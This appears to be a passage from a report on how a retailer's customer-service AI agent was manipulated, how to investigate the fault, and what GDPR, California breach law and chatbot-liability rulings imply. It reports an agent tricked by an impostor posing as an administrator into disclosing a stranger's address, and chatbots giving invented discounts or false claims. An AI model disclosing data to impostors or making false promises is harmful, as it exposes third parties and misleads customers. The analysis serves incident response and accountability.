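If a tool accepted a stranger's number, investigators can see the mismatch in the log. They then have to look for victims on every route to the same code, because the website or the phone line may use it too. The retailer should repair the tool first, even if the model also treated an impostor as an administrator. Testers can confirm the repair by calling the tool directly. Whittaker reports that Meta removed the faulty code path and began checking its other chatbots for the same problem.

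A faulty identity check is harder to investigate, because in the log the attacker looks like a properly verified customer opening their own account. Investigators have to look for other evidence, such as a verification code sent to an unconfirmed address or many accounts recovered from one device. Every approval since the fault appeared is in doubt, so the retailer may have to ask everyone approved in that time, including honest customers, to prove their identity again.

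When the tools and checks worked and only the reply was wrong, as with an invented discount, the fault lies in the model. A new instruction is at best a partial fix, and staff need to replay the attack many times before they trust the fix.

### When a disclosure in a chat is a data breach

According to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure or access. A reply containing a stranger's address fits that definition, whether the customer deceived the agent or just has the same name as the stranger. So does a change of email address that the owner didn't request. It is less clear how the definition applies to a record that entered the model's input but never reached the customer's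 screen, since nobody outside the company saw it.

Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A later notice must explain the delay. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must tell them as well.

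The article, as reproduced by GDPR.eu and Advisera, also requires a company that processes data on another's behalf, as a chatbot supplier may, to tell its client about a breach without undue delay. The client can send the regulator information in phases, so it need not finish its investigation within 72 hours. The client must also document every breach, including those too minor to report.

These deadlines may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Companies would report only high-risk breaches to regulators, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White noted in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*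 that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies.

California, by contrast, requires companies to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025). This limit took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies may take longer if the police need the delay, or if they are still determining the scope of the breach and securing the system. If more than 500 residents receive notices, the company must send a sample notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. The law has no exception for breaches unlikely to cause harm, according to the law firm DWT's *California*, but it covers only certain kinds of data.

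| What the retailer's agent disclosed | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's name, home address and orders | Breach; notify the regulator unless risk is unlikely | Outside the definition of personal information |
| A name with a full card number and its security code | Breach; notify the regulator unless risk is unlikely | Notify the customer |
| An email address and the password for the account | Breach; notify the regulator unless risk is unlikely | Notify the customer |
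| The agent's own instructions, with no customer data | Not a personal-data breach | Not a breach |

The original attack on the retailer falls in the top row. An attacker who posed as an administrator to get a home address would probably count as a risk to the person living there, so a European retailer would have to report the leak. The same leak in California would not trigger this law, although a home address can do more harm than a card number that the bank quickly cancels.

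### Who answers for the agent

A company may also owe the customer in the chat what its chatbot promised. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, although the airline required passengers to apply beforehand. GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* quotes the decision, which described the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website" and held the airline to the chatbot's promise.

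A German appeal court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had falsely told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that users know such systems make mistakes. According to the judgment, published by the claimant Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court rejected both arguments and treated the answers as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as proof that it controlled the chatbot. The case continued after this fix because Aesthetify had refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claim. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling in June as not yet final, with an appeal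 to Germany's highest civil court permitted.

Another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). In the UK, the CMA tells companies that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. Companies that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover, though the guidance itself is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026).

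DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States as of June. However, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that existing American law already binds companies to their chatbots' promises through apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound by the acts of someone it has led others to believe can act for it.

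These sources all deal mainly with chatbots that misled customers, rather than the reverse. The German judges expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions. A customer who invents a manager's approval to get a discount would also have a weaker claim under apparent authority, since they know the approval doesn't exist. But that argument would hardly help the retailer against the stranger whose address it disclosed, because the stranger was never in the chat. In a dispute over a promised discount, the outcome may depend on what the customer typed several turns earlier, which the retailer can show only if it still has the transcript.
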